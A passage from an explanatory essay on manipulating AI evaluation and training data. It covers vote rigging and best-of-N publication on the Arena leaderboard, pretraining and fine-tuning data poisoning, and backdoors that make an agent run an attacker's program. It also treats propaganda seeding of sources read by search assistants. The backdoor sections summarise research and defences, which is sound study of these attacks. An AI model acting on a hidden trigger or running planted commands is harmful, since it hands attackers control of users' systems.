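AI companies compete for ratings too. On the website Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes into account the strength of the opponents each model faced. On the usual scale for such scores, the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

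1 / (1 + 10^((*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)/400)),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their scores. A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a lead of 20 points about 53%.

In a simulated copy of the leaderboard, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could promote a chosen model or demote its competitors. Hiding the models' names offered little protection, because an attacker could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model wrote an answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding a few hundred rigged ones could raise a model's rank.

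A few hundred votes, about 0.02% of 1.7 million, can be enough to move a model past a close rival because it needs to gain only a few points. The seller in the earlier example needed as many fake reviews as honest ones to move an average by a full star. Both results come from simulations and do not show that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard.

Removing votes can have a similar effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that leaving out just 0.003% of the votes could change the top of the ranking, even though every remaining vote was genuine. An outsider can't delete Arena's votes, so this is better evidence that the ranking is fragile than that the attack is practical.

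Arena's developers worked with the researchers who reported the thousand-vote result on defences against such attacks. According to the researchers' analysis, these defences make an attack substantially more expensive. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena added a filter to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently.

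### Publishing only the best score

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best result. This is filtering, because every vote is genuine but the company hides the other versions' scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

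Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters *N* copies of one model and publishes only the highest score. If each copy's score is its true skill plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the published score will exceed the true skill on average by about 0.56σ for two copies, 1.5σ for 10 and 2σ for 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, a company with a weaker set of models overtook a competitor with a stronger set by testing several and publishing the best, much as the three-star product overtook the honestly rated 3.5-star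 one.

The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the scores differ only by noise. LMArena's better argument is that the gain is small and temporary. It calculates that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes on the released model.

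The size of the gain depends on σ. Singh and colleagues' copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which suggests a σ of about 10 and a gain of about 20 points for 27 identical copies. LMArena's estimate implies a σ of about 5. Both imply gains far below the 100 points for 10 versions that Singh and colleagues give in one summary of their simulation. Elsewhere they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects that the variation in this simulation was arbitrary. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is legitimate, because the company has found a better model.

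Singh and colleagues also describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider can test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The votes were genuine, but anyone who took them as ratings of the standard Llama 4 model was misled, so this is closer to spoofing than to filtering.

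Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem more firmly than selective publication. A provider that wants a model's score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Providers may still test several versions in private, see the results and withdraw any version. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions, suggesting three at a time. Instead, since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. Fresh votes should remove most of the gain from luck, but the leaderboard still doesn't show how many versions a provider tried.

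## Poisoned and withheld training data

Developers of language models write very little of the text that their models learn from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. Programs called crawlers copy most of these documents from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page, or comment on one, may contribute to the pretraining data. This is close to Manheim's Model 4.1, in which the victim learns from a public record that the opponent can add to.

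Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Manheim cites an early paper on each. Wang and Chaudhuri studied data poisoning in online learning, where a model keeps updating as new data arrive, and Chen and colleagues used poisoned data to create backdoors in deep-learning verification systems.

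### 250 documents

Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models would take more work to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

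The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase into each training set. They then gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 indicated noticeably damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

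Fake reviews, by contrast, have less effect as honest reviews accumulate. The 100 fakes that raised the earlier three-star product to 4.0 would raise it only to 3.02 if it had 10,000 honest reviews. Every honest review counts toward the same average, whereas clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do little to counter what a model learns about it from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

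In fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller data set, the number of poisoned examples also seems to matter more than their share of the data. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (2026) found that backdoors never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but often succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found limits to this rule. Its backdoor made a model answer "Michael" in German, and with 100,000 clean examples it needed about 500 poisoned ones. The model trained on batches of 128 examples, and the backdoor weakened once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. With 500 poisoned examples, that happens when the whole set exceeds 64,000. But with far more poisoned examples, clean data made the backdoor stronger, so a developer can't count on clean data to dilute an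 attack.

### From gibberish to a working agent

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

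A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% for the largest model.

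Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one attempt. If attempts were independent, an 8% chance of success on each would be enough to produce a score of 93%. The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' lowest dose was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, so the 0.1% dose comes to about 500,000. They tested the lowest dose in a single training run, using only the weaker trigger, and the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. The experiment shows that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but it does not show that a few hundred documents are enough to plant one.

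The effects of other poisoned data can fade when a model is later trained on clean data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points after pretraining but by less than 3 after clean instruction training. Smaller models kept more of the bias. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that had made models comply with harmful requests.

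These results may be compatible, because clean post-training may remove mainly the behaviour that its own examples cover. The preference training in *Sequential Data Poisoning* used examples of harmless and harmful answers, so it worked directly against the behaviour the backdoor produced. Hu and colleagues applied similar safety training, but their backdoor concerned computer commands, and the training left it almost unchanged.

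### Getting in and getting caught

An attacker's document has no effect unless it reaches the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for text posted as a comment on a web page. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. The estimate uses one openly published set of filters, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, many of which may block automated comments.

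They suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But the developer has to find a few documents among billions. Hu and colleagues note that their most effective poison reads like ordinary prose, which leaves a filter little to detect. They put more trust in checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

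Inspecting the finished model detects strong attacks fairly well. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 64 of 108 poisoned models when given the task the attacker had targeted. It caught 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the audit also had to find the targeted task, it identified the right one for 56 of the 108 poisoned models. Adding more poison can also expose the attack. In *SilentCall*, once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoored model became easy to detect even without knowledge of the trigger.

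### A failure where the opponent chose

Backdoored models do well on ordinary tests. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the trigger from their own test prompts, the agents produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

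Suppose a developer wants an agent that is safe on every input but measures performance only on ordinary inputs. The metric matches the goal on almost every input, but not on those the opponent chose. This resembles the extremal Goodhart effect, in which a metric stops tracking the goal in unusual states.

Backdoors only partly fit Manheim's account of the extremal effect, which has two forms. In a regime change, the world itself behaves differently in extreme conditions. In model insufficiency, a simplified model leaves out factors that matter only in those conditions. A backdoor is not a regime change, because nothing in the world changes when the trigger appears. It is closer to model insufficiency, because the fault lies in what the model learned, but the poisoned model has learned a false rule rather than missed a true one.

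Extremal failures also happen because someone optimizes hard enough to reach extreme states, whereas a backdoor needs only its trigger. The trigger can be ordinary text, and Hu and colleagues' more effective one would turn up naturally on the target's computers. An engineer can test a wind gauge in stronger winds, but a developer worried about a backdoor doesn't know which inputs to test.

### Sources built to be found

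In active input spoofing (Model 4.2), the victim chooses its sources instead of taking whatever a crawler brings back, and the opponent tries to influence that choice. Manheim gives two examples, honeypots and Sybil attacks. A honeypot for a search program could be a page that seems to answer the program's query exactly. A Sybil attack uses false identities to make a single claim appear to have many independent sources. If a program accepts any claim that five websites confirm, one person with five websites can get a claim accepted.

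AI assistants that search the web face both problems. Like the pricing bot, they need not learn anything permanently from what they read, but they do decide which pages to open. The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time. Some researchers said Russia was flooding the web with false stories so that language models would absorb them, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

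Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming in a small study. They reported in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that only 5% of chatbot answers contained false claims and that 8% mentioned Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. The mentions clustered around questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, which the team called data voids. On this view, chatbots cite dubious sites because they can find little else.

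The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about stories the network was known to have spread, while Alyukov and colleagues mixed general questions with very specific ones. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics with little mainstream coverage and found that two models each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user would see a false claim.

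The largest measurement, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), concerns citations rather than false claims. It covers 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers mainly blame how the assistants retrieve pages.

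An opponent can use a data void for spoofing. False stories on a subject that nobody else covers make an attractive source, whether they were written for people or programs. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda group under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, and 52% refuted them. Demos also warned of more deliberate planting, in which false material is put on websites made to look credible so that assistants will treat it as reliable.

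### What a model learns from missing data

Reliable sources can also be scarce because their owners keep AI crawlers out. Owners list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can choose to ignore. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

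A rough calculation shows how this could distort a training set. Of the sampled sites that have a robots.txt file, about 13% are misinformation sites. About 53% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites bar OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If GPTBot obeys, misinformation sites make up about 24% of the sites it can still read. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training set, so they cannot say whether models learned from a worse mix. News publishers have good reasons to bar crawlers, such as protecting work they sell, and are not trying to mislead anyone.

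Losing data selectively makes a model wrong, not just less certain as random loss would. Suppose 80 of 100 past borrowers repaid their loans. If half of the records disappear at random, a lender will still estimate that about 80% of borrowers repay. If half of the defaulters' records disappear and all the others remain, the lender will estimate 89%.

People can also withhold data about themselves from a model that makes decisions about them. Some American college applicants take two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college can't reject everyone with a missing score, because many honest applicants took only one test. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the most accurate rule that accounts for hiding rejects anyone who reports only a high ACT score, because accepting them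 would also let in applicants who had hidden a low SAT score.

Researchers used real credit data, including a set from Australia, to measure how much accuracy falls when applicants hide information. One standard method, which trains a separate model for each combination of available facts, was right 80.8% of the time when applicants reported everything they had. When applicants hid whatever hurt their chances, accuracy fell to 54.5%, little better than guessing, since half of the applicants in the test deserved credit. A method that gave applicants no reason to hide anything scored 79.2% either way. Another standard method, which fills gaps with typical values, lost only half a percentage point on the same data, but it lost about ten points when it used all the available facts instead of four.

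The models in these experiments trained on honest data, and applicants hid facts only afterwards, so the experiments test filtering of the data used to make a decision, not of training data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also warn that the remedy may hurt people whose data are missing for innocent reasons, such as immigrants without a credit history.

*Data Leverage* (2020) describes data strikes, in which people protest by withholding or deleting data so that a company has less to train its systems on. Strikers can target one part of a service, for instance by making film recommendations worse for a single genre, and can recruit heavy users, whose data matter most. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places data strikes in a wider field called algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate to steer a model towards a shared aim. Some of these campaigns change data instead of withholding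 it. Like the traders who hide their orders, data strikers may have a legitimate reason, such as wanting better treatment.

### Before or after the victim collects it

Goal co-option, the fifth failure mode, also includes tampering with data. In Model 5.3, the opponent alters stored data or the labels that tell a model what each example is. Manheim gives the example of an attack that makes a classifier much worse by flipping a limited number of training labels. A journal reviewer objected that part of this model seemed the same as Model 4.1. Manheim replied that goal co-option involves changing data at the point where the system trains on it, which may be cheaper and harder to notice than "spoofing data in the wild before ingestion".

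Someone who posts a false comment for a crawler to collect is spoofing, while someone who breaks into the developer's servers and edits the saved copy is co-opting. Both could produce exactly the same training set and model. But the attacks require different access, so checking sources helps against the false comment, while computer security helps against the break-in.

Some cases are borderline. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work on data sets that list web addresses instead of storing text. Someone who buys an expired address on the list can change what the victim will download without touching anything the victim owns. The victim has already chosen the source but has not yet collected the data, so by Manheim's reply this is still spoofing. Fine-tuning data raise a similar question, because developers often get them from outside contractors. A contractor who submits false examples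 is spoofing, but one who can edit other people's stored examples has the kind of access that Model 5.3 describes.

Spoofing can also lead to goal co-option. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, but once the trigger appears, the agent runs whatever program the attacker has put online. That program could give the attacker control of the computer the agent is using.
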